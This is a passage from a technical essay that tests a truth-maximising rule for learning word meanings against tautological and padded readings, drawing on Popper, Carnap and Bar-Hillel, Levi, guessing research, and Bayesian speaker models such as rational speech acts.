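The calculations from here on are additions to that exchange, intended to test the two replies. Add a reading C on which both sentences mean 2+2=4, and give it a prior of one in a million, so that the pool is practically unchanged. C's interpretation of the second sentence contains no claim about meaning, so it scores 1. Its interpretation of the first sentence is certainly true, which satisfies a speaker who claims to be always right and counts 0.6 for one who claims to be right 60% of the time:

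0.2 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84.

So C scores 0.84 against B's 0.330, assuming that 2+2=4 counts as a local state that the speaker describes. If it doesn't, the speaker's claims about local states are irrelevant to it, and C scores 1.

C's tiny prior delays it only briefly. With the lower first-round score of 0.84, C becomes as probable as B after about 20 rounds, and its probability then approaches 1. C's score falls at first because B is gaining on A and B's speaker makes the more modest claim, but it never drops below 0.68. B's score is at most about 0.37 before C becomes common.

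The example also allows an emptier reading, on which both sentences are meaningless. This reading scores 1 whatever is in the pool, because the example's arithmetic treats a meaningless sentence as compatible with everything. It is very nearly the reading that the second reply was supposed to deal with. The pool does test it, but a claim such as "when I describe a local state, it always obtains" can't be wrong about a sentence that describes no state. Neither reply works here, because the speaker's claims favour readings that make sentences true, as a truth-maximising rule does, and no remark in the pool conflicts with an empty reading.

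### Remarks that an empty reading contradicts

The replies do better with a different second sentence. Suppose A and B interpret the first sentence as before, but both give the second an 80% chance of meaning "my first statement is about the weather" and a 20% chance of meaning nothing. "My first statement is about the weather" is false if the first sentence means 2+2=4 or means nothing.

Suppose that A and B have almost all the probability. C's interpretation of the first sentence holds only if the second means nothing, so it scores 0.2. C's interpretation of the second sentence scores 1, so the product of its scores is 0.2. A and B each score 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 on the first sentence and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92 on the second, for a product of 0.846. They fall short of 1 because they leave a 10% chance that the first sentence means nothing. C's odds relative to either of them shrink by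 a factor of about four in the first round, and its probability soon becomes negligible.

Suppose that C has almost all the probability. Under the pool, both sentences mean 2+2=4, so C scores 1. A and B still assign probability 0.8 to the first statement being about the weather, but under the pool it isn't. They score 1 on the first sentence and 0.2 on the second. The learner now treats the sensible readings as misunderstandings of the speaker.

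The turning point lies between these cases. Let *h* be the combined probability of A and B, with C holding the rest. The pool then gives the second sentence a probability of 0.8*h* of being the remark about the weather, and the first a probability of 0.9*h* of being about the weather. The scores are

A and B: (1 − 0.08*h*) × (0.2 + 0.72*h*)

C: 1 − 0.8*h*.

| Combined probability of A and B | Score of A and of B | Score of C |
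|---|---|---|
| Almost 100% | 0.846 | 0.200 |
| 60% | 0.602 | 0.520 |
| 50% | 0.538 | 0.600 |
| Almost 0% | 0.200 | 1.000 |

The scores are equal at *h* ≈ 0.54. Repeated updating eliminates C if A and B start above that value, and C takes over if they start below it. The second reply is therefore correct if the speaker says things about their meaning that an empty reading contradicts, and the learner initially gives enough probability to readings that recognise those remarks.

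Only the right interpretation of the speaker's remarks about meaning needs more than half of the prior. The correct reading of the whole language, which has countless rivals, does not need a majority by itself. Readings that interpret those remarks correctly can disagree about nearly everything else. For example, A and B disagree about the first sentence, so at least one of them is wrong, but both count against C because they agree about the second.

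However, these remarks correct only the mistakes they mention. A and B receive the same score in every round, so the learner can't learn whether the first sentence is about cold or rain. The speaker would have to add something like "I was talking about water falling from the sky", and the learner would have to understand it.

### When speakers claim to be truthful

A remark that excludes the tautological reading may still allow many weak readings. "It is raining or there has been no earthquake here today" is at least partly about the weather, so "my first statement is about the weather" may not exclude it. The rule still improves on truth-maximising here, because it gives this reading the same score as the plain reading, "It is raining", and so leaves their prior odds unchanged.

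But honest people also say that they tell the truth, and then the old problem returns. Take two readings that both give the second sentence an 80% chance of meaning "when I describe a local state, it always obtains". Both give the first sentence a 10% chance of meaning nothing. Otherwise the plain reading takes it to mean that it is raining, and the padded one adds "or there has been no earthquake here today". With a credence of 0.3 in rain, the plain reading scores

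0.1 + 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.496

on the first sentence, and the padded reading scores almost exactly 1. They score the same on the second. The padded reading's odds therefore roughly double in each round, however small its prior was. Better evidence that it is raining slows this down, as it does under the soft rule, but doesn't stop it unless the learner is certain.

This undermines one of the author's main arguments for the rule, that the correct meaning is a *fixed point*, a state that further updating leaves unchanged, because no slight reinterpretation would make the speaker's explanations fit better. Any reading that has all the probability is a fixed point, since rescaling restores whatever probability an update removes. A designer also needs the correct reading to recover after losing a little probability to a rival. In the earthquake case the plain reading doesn't recover, because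 the padded one is a slight reinterpretation that does fit the speaker's claim to truthfulness better.

Speakers who admit to mistakes may be more useful. "I sometimes get the weather wrong" is false on the tautological reading. It is also false if every report includes the padding "or the speaker is mistaken", which a ban on weak propositions could not exclude. But the usefulness of such an admission depends a lot on how the learner scores it. The proposal's example scores a claim of 60% reliability one description at a time, with 0.6 for a true description and 0.4 for a false one. Suppose the speaker in the weather example says "I'm right 95% of the time", and the learner knows the weather and scores the 100 reports the same way. Each of the five mistakes then counts 0.05 on the intended reading but 0.95 on a reading that makes all the reports true. The intended reading scores lower by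 a factor of 19⁵, or about 2.5 million, so the learner concludes that the speaker made no mistakes.

Comparing the claim with the whole record would be better. If a speaker is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of exactly 95 correct reports in 100 is about 18%, and the chance of 100 is about 0.6%. Scoring the admission by the total therefore favours the intended reading over the tautological one by about 30 to 1. The proposal doesn't specify which method a learner should use when there are many reports, and its example uses the one that gives the wrong result.

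### Where a good starting point could come from

A fixed point's *basin of attraction* is the set of priors from which updating leads to it. In the weather example, C's basin consists of all priors that give A and B a combined probability below about 54%. The proposal explicitly relies on the learner starting in the right basin. The hope is that there are only a few fixed points, so the prior need not be very precise, and that researchers can find a version of the rule with an especially large correct basin.

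Demski is less optimistic about a related model, in which question-answering systems choose their successors. *Learning Normativity* predicts that it will have "lots of crazy fixed points", and *Recursive Quantilizers II* argues that many internally consistent systems of values should have basins of similar size. That model differs from a rule for learning meanings, so this doesn't settle how many fixed points such a rule has. But C shows that an absurd one can be quite stable. Once C dominates, further explanation makes things worse. If the speaker repeats that the first statement was about the weather, A and B lose another factor of five because they give the remark its intended meaning, and C loses nothing.

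Demski's follow-up tries to protect people's influence by taking their feedback literally in the first step and allowing only later steps to reinterpret it. Demski suggests that early in training, starting again from scratch with the new feedback included may often be better than trusting a half-trained system to understand it. The proposal about meaning has only a prior, which the speaker's remarks narrow down, and no literal first step. Its author calls its ability to stay responsive to people "questionable".

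A designer could supply the missing step by starting from a language model that already knows English. The model would probably recognise most remarks about meaning and so start well inside the right basin. It would then avoid reading statements as 2+2=4 mainly because of what it already knew, and the speaker's explanations could refine its understanding of less settled words such as "fair". Padded readings would still benefit when a speaker claims to be truthful, because under this rule their probability can grow from even the smallest prior.

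## The trade-off between content and probability

Philosophers of science met the same difficulty when they asked what makes a theory worth having. One natural answer is that a good theory is a probable one, and Karl Popper argued against it for decades. The core of the argument, as Popper gives it in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), needs only two forecasts. Let *a* be "it will rain on Friday" and *b* "it will be fine on Saturday". Someone who asserts both says at least as much as someone who asserts only one, and is at most as likely to be right. With Ct for content and *p* for probability,

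Ct(*a*) ≤ Ct(*ab*) ≥ Ct(*b*), but *p*(*a*) ≥ *p*(*ab*) ≤ *p*(*b*).

If rain on Friday has a probability of 0.3, a dry Saturday has a probability of 0.7 and the two are independent, the forecast of both has a probability of only 0.21. Likewise, a theory about all the planets is less probable than the part of it that deals with Mars. Popper concluded that anyone who wants knowledge to grow can't also aim for high probability. Someone who cared only about high probability should say as little as possible, and would do best to assert tautologies. A truth-maximising learner applies the same policy to other people's statements by interpreting them as tautologies.

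### Two measures of content

Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, put numbers on the idea that a statement's content is what it rules out. Their running example is a census of three people that records only whether each is male or female, and young or old. It has 64 possible results. "The first is a young man and the second a young woman" leaves four of them open and excludes the other 60. Each possible result gets a weight, the weights add up to 1, and the probability *m* of a statement is the total weight of the results that make it true. Two measures of content follow:

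cont(*s*) = 1 − *m*(*s*)

inf(*s*) = −log₂ *m*(*s*).

Carnap and Bar-Hillel meant *m* to be a logical probability, which holds before any evidence comes in. The comparison below departs from this by using the climate figures for the candidate meanings of "it is raining".

| Proposition | Probability | cont | inf (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is raining hard | 0.10 | 0.90 | 3.32 |
| It is raining | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.74 |
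| It is raining or overcast | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| 2+2=4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| It is raining and it is not raining | 0 | 1 | infinite |

They kept both measures because their intuitions about adding information conflicted. Suppose someone learns three unrelated facts, each with a probability of one half. The facts add 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 by the first measure, although the third seems as informative as the first. By the second measure, each adds one bit. But the second measure also has an odd consequence. If two statements each narrow 64 possibilities to 32, and only one possibility is consistent with both, each statement carries one bit but together they carry six.

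On both measures, every truth of mathematics, such as 17 × 19 = 323, has zero content, though Carnap and Bar-Hillel allow that such a truth may be informative in some other sense. A contradiction has the most content. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accept this result because information in their sense need not be true, and they remark that a contradiction is "too informative to be true". Content is no better than probability as a sole aim, because a learner that maximised it would interpret everything people say as a contradiction.

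Carnap and Bar-Hillel prove that, on the second measure, the information a statement *h* adds to evidence *e* is −log₂ of the probability of *h* given *e*. The soft truth score, expressed in bits, is a sum of these amounts, because each credence is the probability of the attributed proposition given whatever else the learner knows. So the soft rule favours the reading on which the speaker's statements would give the learner the least information.

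### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians can answer Popper by separating a claim's probability before the evidence from its probability afterwards. The claim's content depends on the first, and we want the second to be high for anything we believe. In the weather example, "It is raining" is both informative and well supported, because its probability starts at 0.30, which gives it 1.74 bits of content, and rises to 0.89 after the speaker reports rain.

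*Critical Rationalism vs. Inductive and Subjective Interpretations of Probability* (2011) restates a rejoinder that Popper and David Miller published in 1983. Any claim A is equivalent to the conjunction of "A or B" and "A or not B". Let A be rain and B the speaker's report of it. "Rain or a report" follows from the report, so the report raises its probability from 0.335 to 1. "Rain or no report" is supposed to be the part of A that goes beyond the evidence, and the report lowers its probability from 0.965 to 0.891. On this view, the evidence supports only what it already entails and counts against the rest.

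The arithmetic is right, and the way of dividing up A isn't arbitrary. Carnap and Bar-Hillel had proved that what A adds to B, by their first measure, is the content of "if B then A", which is the same proposition as "A or not B". But "rain or no report" was nearly certain initially mainly because the speaker usually doesn't report rain. Once the speaker does report it, the proposition can be true only if it rains. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella cares about the probability of rain, which has almost tripled.

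The Bayesian reply therefore stands as an account of how firmly to believe a given proposition. It doesn't help with choosing a proposition, because Popper's inequality holds whatever the evidence. After the report, "it is raining or overcast" has a probability of 0.94, and 2+2=4 still has a probability of 1. Levi (2005), in *Degrees of Belief*, argues that an inquirer who wants to settle a question by choosing the most probable answer will always choose the weakest, which amounts to refusing to answer. Bayesians can avoid choosing by keeping a credence in every answer. Levi objects that Bayesians who do this never believe anything truly or falsely, since a judgement that something is probable is neither true nor false. This seems acceptable for a machine that can act on its credences. But a truth-maximising rule can't avoid choosing, because it uses the probabilities of propositions to select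 which one the speaker means.

### Levi's rule for accepting an answer

Levi's own proposal gives the inquirer two aims, to avoid error and to gain information. The inquirer starts with a list of complete answers, exactly one of which is true, and may accept one of them or a disjunction such as "the first or the second". Accepting a true answer *h* is worth α + (1 − α)Cont(*h*), and accepting a false one is worth only (1 − α)Cont(*h*), where Cont(*h*) = 1 − *M*(*h*). Taking the expected value, dropping a constant and dividing by α gives

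*Q*(*h*) − *q* × *M*(*h*), where *q* = (1 − α)/α.

*Q* is the inquirer's credence. *M* is also a probability measure, but it represents the value of information rather than belief, so the two can differ. For instance, an inquirer who values simple theories can give them a low *M* without thinking them likely. Levi calls *q* the degree of boldness and restricts it to between 0 and 1 so that no false answer is worth more than a true one. Suspending judgement amounts to accepting the disjunction of all the answers, which scores 1 − *q*. Because *q* is at most 1, this score is never lower than a contradiction's score of 0.

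The inquirer rejects every complete answer whose credence *Q* is less than *qM* and accepts that the truth is among the others. Olsson (2006), in *Potential Answers*, gives the example of predicting the colour of a liquid after a chemical reaction. Red has a credence of 0.9, white 0.09 and blue 0.01, and *M* is 1/3 for each. With *q* = 0.3 the threshold for rejection is 0.1, so the inquirer rejects white and blue and accepts "red". With *q* = 0.2 the threshold falls to 0.067, so the inquirer rejects only blue and accepts "red or white". At *q* = 0 the inquirer never rejects any answer, which is the same as maximising probability.

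### Good guesses

Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, find a similar balance in ordinary guessing. In their example, Latif has offers from four law schools. Going by past applicants, the chances are 38% for Yale, 30% for Harvard, 20% for Stanford and 12% for NYU. "Yale" and "Yale or Harvard" are both sensible guesses about where he will go. "Not Yale" would be a strange guess, even though it has a 62% chance of being right. So would "Yale, Stanford or NYU", which at 70% is slightly more probable than "Yale or Harvard" at 68%. Evidently people aren't just maximising probability when they guess. *Guessing as Compression* points out that if they were, "some country will win the World Cup" would be an excellent prediction.

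On Dorst and Mandelkern's account, the expected value of a guess *g* is

*P*(*g*) × *J*^*I*(*g*),

where *P*(*g*) is its probability, *I*(*g*) is the share of the complete answers that it rules out, and *J*, which is at least 1, represents how much the guesser values information. "Yale" rules out three answers in four, "Yale or Harvard" two, and "somewhere" none. If *J* is below 1.67, the best guess is that he will go to one of the four. Between 1.67 and 2.80 it is "Yale, Harvard or Stanford", from there to 10.25 it is "Yale or Harvard", and above that it is "Yale". No value of *J* makes "not Yale" the best guess, because "Yale, Harvard or Stanford" rules out equally many answers and is more probable.

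A false guess has no value on this account, so a contradiction has less value than any guess that might be true. Levi's formula can rank a contradiction above such a guess. If the question is only whether Latif will go to Yale, "yes" scores 0.38 − *q*/2, which is below zero for *q* above 0.76, while "he will and he won't" scores zero. Levi's inquirer would still not accept the contradiction, since "no" scores higher than both, but Dorst and Mandelkern want a theory that also ranks the guesses people don't make.

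Their discussion of the guess "Yale, or he has a birthmark on his left toe" is more useful for interpretation. The guess is padded in the same way as "it is raining or there has been no earthquake here today". He might have the birthmark and go to any of the four schools, so the guess rules none of them out. On their measure it therefore has no more content than "somewhere", and it is less likely to be true, so it can never be the best guess. The measure works because it counts only what a guess rules out about the question at hand.

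The exact formula is disputed. Skipper, in *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, argues that it violates some plausible constraints on good guesses and offers another. Linnemann and Azhar (2024), in *Better permissible guesses*, give a simpler account that doesn't use expected value. Both alternatives keep the trade-off between content and probability.

### How people trade accuracy for precision

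Psychologists measured such a trade-off in the 1990s. In one experiment from *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995), respondents compared two estimates of the number of United Nations members in 1987, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300", and were told that the right answer was 159. Ninety per cent thought the first estimate was better, although only the second included the correct answer.

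Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, then studied the people who produce estimates, asking three groups the same 42 general-knowledge questions, such as the date of the first transatlantic flight. The 44 students in the first group answered as if a friend had asked in casual conversation, and chose how precise to be by marking an interval on one of several scales. The 43 in the second group were asked for intervals they were 95% sure contained the answer. The 44 in the third gave a best guess and a plus-or-minus error.

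| Group | Intervals containing the right answer |
|---|---|
| Free choice of scale | 55% |
| 95% confidence intervals | 43% |
| Best guess, plus or minus an error | 45% |

Asking for 95% certainty did not produce significantly wider intervals. To reach 95%, the median respondent in the second group would have had to make their intervals 17 times as wide, and the best respondent five times as wide. The first group could always have been right by circling the whole range, but they circled it only 16% of the time. In all three groups, a person's errors tended to be larger on the questions where they gave wider intervals, so a listener could judge from the width roughly how large an error to expect.

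Overconfidence is the usual explanation for intervals that are too narrow, and these numbers alone don't rule it out. But it can't explain the United Nations result, because those respondents knew the answer when they chose the false estimate. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) also found that people who could make their answers as coarse as they liked often gave answers that didn't meet their own standard of confidence, because anything safer would have been too uninformative. They did this most when they knew little, and some avoided the conflict by answering "don't know" when they could. People seem to knowingly risk being wrong, at least sometimes, in order to say something useful. Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) had already found that people adjust how coarsely they report what they remember to balance being right against being informative.

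This is a problem for a learner that scores readings by truth. People are reliable about whether it is raining, but about half of their estimates in these studies were false. Yaniv and Foster imagine someone who puts the population of the United States at 200 to 260 million. At the median factor of 17, a learner that widened such intervals until 95% of them were true would take the speaker to mean anything from below zero to 740 million. That reading would discard the precision for which the speaker had accepted a risk of error.

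### An empty meaning is still a definite hypothesis

The comparison with Popper is limited because his argument is about what somebody asserts, whereas the learner's hypotheses are about what a sentence means. "This sentence means that 2+2=4" is a definite claim about a speaker, and it is false of most sentences. If the learner starts with a million equally probable meanings, this claim carries about 20 bits, the same as "this sentence means that it is raining". So the hypothesis is informative even though the proposition it attributes to the speaker is empty.

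Weakening a proposition doesn't weaken the hypothesis that a sentence means it. "It is raining" entails "it is raining or overcast", but "the sentence means that it is raining" doesn't entail "the sentence means that it is raining or overcast". If the sentence has only one meaning, the two hypotheses exclude each other, and Popper's inequality doesn't imply that either is more probable. A weaker hypothesis would be "the sentence means something about the weather", which is more probable because it is true on many different readings. The truth-maximising rule favours the tautological reading because it treats the probability of a proposition as a reason to think that the speaker meant it, which the theory of probability doesn't justify.

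Popper's worry also applies when we ask how anyone could refute such a hypothesis. A reading predicts what people will say only when combined with an assumption about speakers. If we assume that they never say anything false, the intended reading rules out reports of rain on dry days, so the 3.5 such reports in the weather example count against it. The tautological reading rules out nothing, since a truthful speaker could state a truth of arithmetic in any weather. Yet there is plenty of evidence against it, because the speaker reported rain on 28.5 of the 30 rainy days and only 3.5 of the 70 dry ones, and remarks about arithmetic would be unlikely to depend on the weather. We can't use that evidence if we assume only that speakers are truthful and nothing about when they choose to speak.

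### Reading too much into a sentence

A designer might keep scoring by truth and add a reward for content. Related ideas are common. Bayesian models of learning also favour smaller hypotheses, though for a different reason, and some researchers grade explanations of language models partly by how informative they are. Levi's formula is easy to adapt for this purpose. A reading's score is the share of reports it makes true, minus *q* times the average share of days on which the propositions it attributes are true.

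The tautological reading then scores 1 − *q*. The intended reading makes 95% of the reports true, with an average share of 0.32 × 0.3 + 0.68 × 0.7 = 0.572. It therefore scores 0.95 − 0.572*q* and beats the tautological reading if *q* is more than about 0.12. However, it still loses to other candidates. One takes "it is raining" to mean that today is one of the 32 days on which the speaker said so, and "it is not raining" to mean that today is one of the other 68.

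| Reading | Reports true | Average share of days | Score at *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tautological | 100% | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Intended | 95% | 0.572 | 0.664 |
| Padded with "or the speaker is mistaken" | 100% | 0.593 | 0.703 |
| The days on which the speaker said it | 100% | 0.565 | 0.718 |

The list of days beats the intended reading on truth and on content, so changing *q* can't help. Without any reward for content, the list ties with the tautological reading, and the smallest reward puts it ahead. Rewarding content more heavily makes matters worse, because the learner can tie the list to particular dates. The 32 dates are a tiny share of the days in a century, so the proposition gains content. It also becomes useless, because it has no bearing on tomorrow's weather and the learner will add another date when the speaker next reports rain.

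A preference for simple readings helps against the list of days, since specifying 32 days out of 100 takes about 87 bits. It doesn't help against a shorter reading that is true on the same days, in which "it is raining" means "I am saying 'it is raining'". This reading is contingent, has about as much content as the intended one, and makes every past or future report true, but only as a report about the speaker's own words.

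Dorst and Mandelkern's way of measuring content does better. Suppose the question is whether it is raining, which has two complete answers. Under the intended reading, every report rules out one of them, so this reading scores 0.95 × √*J*. The list of days includes both rainy and dry days, so knowing that today is on it rules out neither answer. "I am saying 'it is raining'" and the padding about the speaker's mistakes also rule out neither. These readings all score 1, as the tautological reading does, so the intended reading scores higher when *J* exceeds about 1.11.

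The improvement depends on giving the learner the right question. If the learner assumed the speaker was answering "what are you saying?", the reading about the speaker's own words would rule out half the possible answers and make every report true, so it would score highest at any value of *J*. Knowing which question a sentence answers is a large part of knowing what it means. The learner might get the question from the setting, for example by noticing that the speaker is looking out of the window, but if somebody has asked the question aloud, the learner has to interpret that sentence too.

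## Asking why a sentence was said instead of whether it is true

A speaker who says "it is raining" on a rainy morning could have said "it is not raining" instead. That choice is evidence about what the two sentences mean, but a truth-maximising rule does not use it. A Bayesian learner does, by favouring the readings under which the speaker was most likely to choose that sentence over others in that situation.

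### Two kinds of evidence

When a speaker says *s* in situation *w*, the cautious version of the soft rule gives each reading *r* a new probability proportional to

P(*r*) × P(*r*(*s*) is true),

while a Bayesian learner makes it proportional to

P(*r*) × P(*s* | *r*, *w*).

The first formula would be right for a learner whose evidence was unusual, consisting of verdicts on sentences drawn at random. For example, someone writes "it is raining" on one card and "it is not raining" on another, and draws one without looking. A judge who knows both the language and the weather then announces whether the sentence is true. If the card reads "it is raining" and the judge says "true", the verdict favours the tautological reading, which made it certain, over the intended reading, which gave it a probability of only 0.3 (for a learner who knows only the climate). But over repeated draws the judge would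 reject about half of the cards, and the first rejection would refute the tautological reading.

Speakers mostly avoid sentences they think are false, so the learner never sees a sentence marked false. A truth-maximising rule treats each assertion as a sentence picked at random that turned out to be true. It therefore counts all the evidence that favours the tautological reading and none of the evidence that would refute it.

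The Bayesian formula also extends easily to many reports. Goodman and Lassiter (2014) point out in *Probabilistic Semantics and Pragmatics* that if the observations are independent given the hypothesis, a learner can take them one at a time and use the posterior after each as the prior for the next.

### The hundred reports again

To predict the reports, each reading needs a *speaker model*, an assumption about how speakers choose their sentences, given what the sentences mean and what the speakers believe. For the intended reading, assume that the speaker says the true sentence 95% of the time. On the tautological reading, truth gives the speaker no reason to prefer either sentence. The most favourable assumption that leaves out the weather is that the speaker says "it is raining" 32% of the time, rain or shine. The log-likelihoods of the 100 reports are then

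Intended: 95 × log₂ 0.95 + 5 × log₂ 0.05 ≈ −28.6 bits

Tautological: 32 × log₂ 0.32 + 68 × log₂ 0.68 ≈ −90.4 bits.

The intended reading was five points behind on the hard truth score, but it leads by 61.8 bits, or odds of about four billion billion to one, when we ask why the sentences were said. The table breaks down this lead.

| Report | Number | Gain for the intended reading, per report (bits) | Total (bits) |
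|---|---|---|---|
| "It is raining", rainy day | 28.5 | 1.57 | 44.7 |
| "It is raining", dry day | 3.5 | −2.68 | −9.4 |
| "It is not raining", rainy day | 1.5 | −3.77 | −5.6 |
| "It is not raining", dry day | 66.5 | 0.48 | 32.1 |

Mistakes still count against the intended reading, but correct reports now count in its favour, and there are many more of them. Each gain in the table is log₂ [P(*s* | *w*) / P(*s*)], which compares how often the speaker says the sentence in that weather with how often they say it overall. The average gain over all reports is

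Σ P(*s*, *w*) × log₂ [P(*s* | *w*) / P(*s*)] = 0.904 − 0.286 = 0.618 bits.

This average is the *mutual information* between the words and the weather. Our uncertainty about what the speaker will say is 0.904 bits before we look outside and 0.286 bits afterwards. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only if the words and the weather are independent. A less reliable speaker therefore slows the learner down without misleading it. If the speaker were wrong 20% of the time, the average gain would still be 0.236 bits.

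Asking why a sentence was said reverses the earlier result about head starts. If the tautological reading begins 100 bits ahead, it loses its lead after about 162 reports. If other statements are as closely tied to the facts as weather reports are, a dictionary that takes 100,000 bits to state makes up for its length after about 162,000 statements.

The learner doesn't need to be certain about the weather. Suppose the learner listening to the roof has credences in rain of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. On the intended reading, the three reports of rain have probabilities 0.86, 0.86 and 0.77, which multiply to 0.57. On the tautological reading, each has probability 0.32, which gives 0.033 for all three. The odds are therefore 17 to 1 for the intended reading, where the soft rule gave 1.5 to 1 against it. But a learner that knows only the climate expects "it is raining" with probability 0.32 on either reading,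 so a single report is no evidence for one over the other. The learner needs some evidence about the circumstances from another source, which is a difficulty for sentences that people accept in all circumstances.

The learner can reject the reading "it is raining, or there has been no earthquake here today" for the same reason as the tautology. That reading is true on practically every day, so it gives the speaker no reason to say the sentence only when it rains. The learner cannot reject "it is raining, or the speaker is mistaken about whether it is" in this way. People who believe that it is raining also believe this padded reading, and people who believe that it is dry believe neither it nor the plain one, so both readings predict the same reports. The learner can then choose between them only by its prior, which will favour the plain reading if it favours shorter ones.

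### The size principle

Likelihood also penalises meanings that are merely too weak. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) provides the simplest speaker model that shows this. Its *uniformly truthful* speaker picks at random among all the sentences that are true in the situation. If *n*(*w*) sentences are true in situation *w*, each has probability 1/*n*(*w*), and false sentences have probability zero. Weakening a meaning makes more sentences true, so it lowers the probability of each.

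Suppose the speaker has kept a weather diary for 100 days and randomly picks a true sentence of the form "it was raining on day *d*". The number of true sentences depends on what "raining" means.

| "Raining" means | True sentences | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| It is raining hard | 10 | 1/10 |
| It is raining | 30 | 1/30 |
| It is raining or overcast | 60 | 1/60 |
| Something exists | 100 | 1/100 |

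The speaker now picks five times, and each time names a day with rain, though on one of them the rain was light. That day rules out "it is raining hard". The other three meanings make all five sentences true, so a truth score can't separate them. But the five sentences are 2⁵ = 32 times as probable if "raining" means rain as they are if it means rain or overcast skies, and about 412 times as probable as they are if it means that something exists. In general, if a meaning *h* covers |*h*| cases, it gives *k* true examples, picked at random with repeats allowed, a probability of

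(1/|*h*|)ᵏ.

This is the *size principle*. The smallest meaning that fits all the examples makes them most probable, and its advantage grows with every example. If it had rained hard on all five days, "it is raining hard" would have been favoured over "it is raining" by 3⁵, or 243 to 1, because a speaker choosing from 30 wet days would rarely pick all five from the ten with hard rain. Small meanings need no separate reward for content here, because their advantage comes from how the speaker chooses examples.

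A model that assumes speakers are always truthful fails at the first mistake, because one false sentence gives the correct meaning a likelihood of zero. Letting the speaker name any of the 100 days at random 5% of the time fixes this. If the speaker then calls a dry, overcast day rainy, that sentence favours the meaning "it is raining or overcast" over "it is raining" by a factor of about 33, and it takes about five correct sentences to offset it. Such mistakes would occur in only 1.5% of sentences.

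The principle also depends on who chooses the examples. If the learner points at a wet day in the diary and asks whether it was raining, the speaker will say yes under all three remaining meanings, so the answer doesn't favour the smaller ones. This matters for experiments on children's word learning.

### A habit in place of a meaning

The lead of 61.8 bits assumes that if both sentences mean 2+2=4, the speaker will use them without regard to the weather. Defenders of the tautological reading needn't accept this. Suppose instead that the speaker habitually says "it is raining" 95% of the time on wet days and 5% of the time on dry days. The tautological reading combined with this habit predicts every report exactly as well as the intended reading does, so its log-likelihood is also −28.6 bits, and no number of further reports can separate them.

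English speakers have such a habit with "bless you", which they say when somebody sneezes and hardly ever otherwise, though the words don't mean that somebody has sneezed. We therefore can't work out what a phrase means from its mutual information with the circumstances alone. The mutual information doesn't show whether a speaker is honest either, because the reading that swaps rain and dry weather also scores −28.6 bits if we assume the speaker says the false thing 95% of the time.

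Merrill and colleagues prove when one can work out a relation between meanings, such as whether one sentence entails another, from the probabilities of texts. For a fixed speaker model, this is possible if and only if any two assignments of meaning that disagree about the relation also disagree about the probability of at least one text. They consider this a weak condition, since meaning obviously influences what people say. But the speaker model has to stay fixed, because a learner that can choose a new set of speaker habits for every reading can always cancel out the difference in probabilities.

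A preference for simple hypotheses helps only a little. The intended reading needs a dictionary and one general rule, that people say what they believe. The tautological reading needs no dictionary, but it needs a list of habits describing when people say each sentence, and for plain reports that list is about as long as the dictionary. The list grows when the same words appear in other kinds of sentence. If the speaker tells a household robot, "If it is raining, bring in the washing", a robot with the tautological reading will treat the condition as always true and bring the washing in every day. It could learn another habit for this request, and more for questions and promises, whereas one dictionary entry for "raining" covers them all. It could also derive all these habits from a single table that pairs "raining" with rain, but that table is a dictionary, and the claim that everything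 really means 2+2=4 then adds nothing.

For some purposes, it hardly matters whether a learner explains a report of rain by the habit or by the intended meaning. Both make rain equally probable after the report, so either learner would take an umbrella. But, as with the padding about mistakes, a learner that assumes the habit would never infer that the speaker was wrong about the weather. To rule out the habit on principle, a designer has to assume that speakers choose words for their meaning.

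### Speakers who want to be understood

The *rational speech act* framework makes that assumption. As Sumers and colleagues set it out, it begins with an imaginary *literal listener*, who knows only what the words conventionally mean and rules out the situations in which the sentence would be false. The speaker tends to choose sentences that would lead this listener towards the truth. A *pragmatic listener* then works backwards from the sentence to the situations in which such a speaker would have chosen it. With *u* for the sentence and *w* for the situation,

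Literal listener: L₀(*w* | *u*) ∝ P(*w*) if *u* is true in *w*, and 0 otherwise

Speaker: S₁(*u* | *w*) ∝ exp(β × ln L₀(*w* | *u*))

Pragmatic listener: L₁(*w* | *u*) ∝ S₁(*u* | *w*) × P(*w*).

The number β represents how consistently the speaker picks the most informative sentence. They choose almost at random when β is near zero and nearly always pick the most informative one when it is high.

The weather example shows how this works if we add a third sentence, "it is raining hard". It rains hard on 10% of days and lightly on 20%. A literal listener who hears "it is raining" gives hard rain a probability of 1/3, while a listener who hears "it is raining hard" is certain of hard rain. With β = 1, a speaker in hard rain weights the two sentences 1/3 to 1, so they say "it is raining hard" three times out of four.

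| Weather | Share of days | Says "raining hard" | Says "raining" | Says "not raining" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard rain | 10% | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| Light rain | 20% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Dry | 70% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A pragmatic listener who hears "it is raining" compares 0.10 × 0.25 with 0.20 × 1 and gives hard rain a probability of only 11%, because the speaker would probably have mentioned hard rain. In a more familiar example from Sumers and colleagues, someone who says they ate some of the cookies suggests that they didn't eat them all.

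On the tautological reading, every entry in the table would be 33%. No sentence would change the literal listener's beliefs, so all would be equally useful, and a speaker trying to inform people would have no reason to reserve one for wet days. The model therefore doesn't allow the tautological reading to be combined with an assumed habit of saying a particular sentence on wet days, and the reading loses about 1.5 bits per report.

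The model also counts against the slightly weak meaning that gained 1.5 points on the hard truth score. If "it is raining" means that it is raining or overcast, both of the original sentences are true on a dry, overcast day. "It is raining" gives the actual weather a probability of 30/60, and "it is not raining" gives it 30/70. With β = 1, the model therefore predicts that the speaker will say "it is raining" on 54% of such days, but in the record they say it on 5%.

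This protection depends on the learner having the right assumption about why people speak. A learner that expected every phrase to inform somebody would conclude that "bless you" means "someone has sneezed". Sumers and colleagues warn that a listener with the wrong model of the speaker will draw the wrong conclusions.

### What text reveals without any view of the weather

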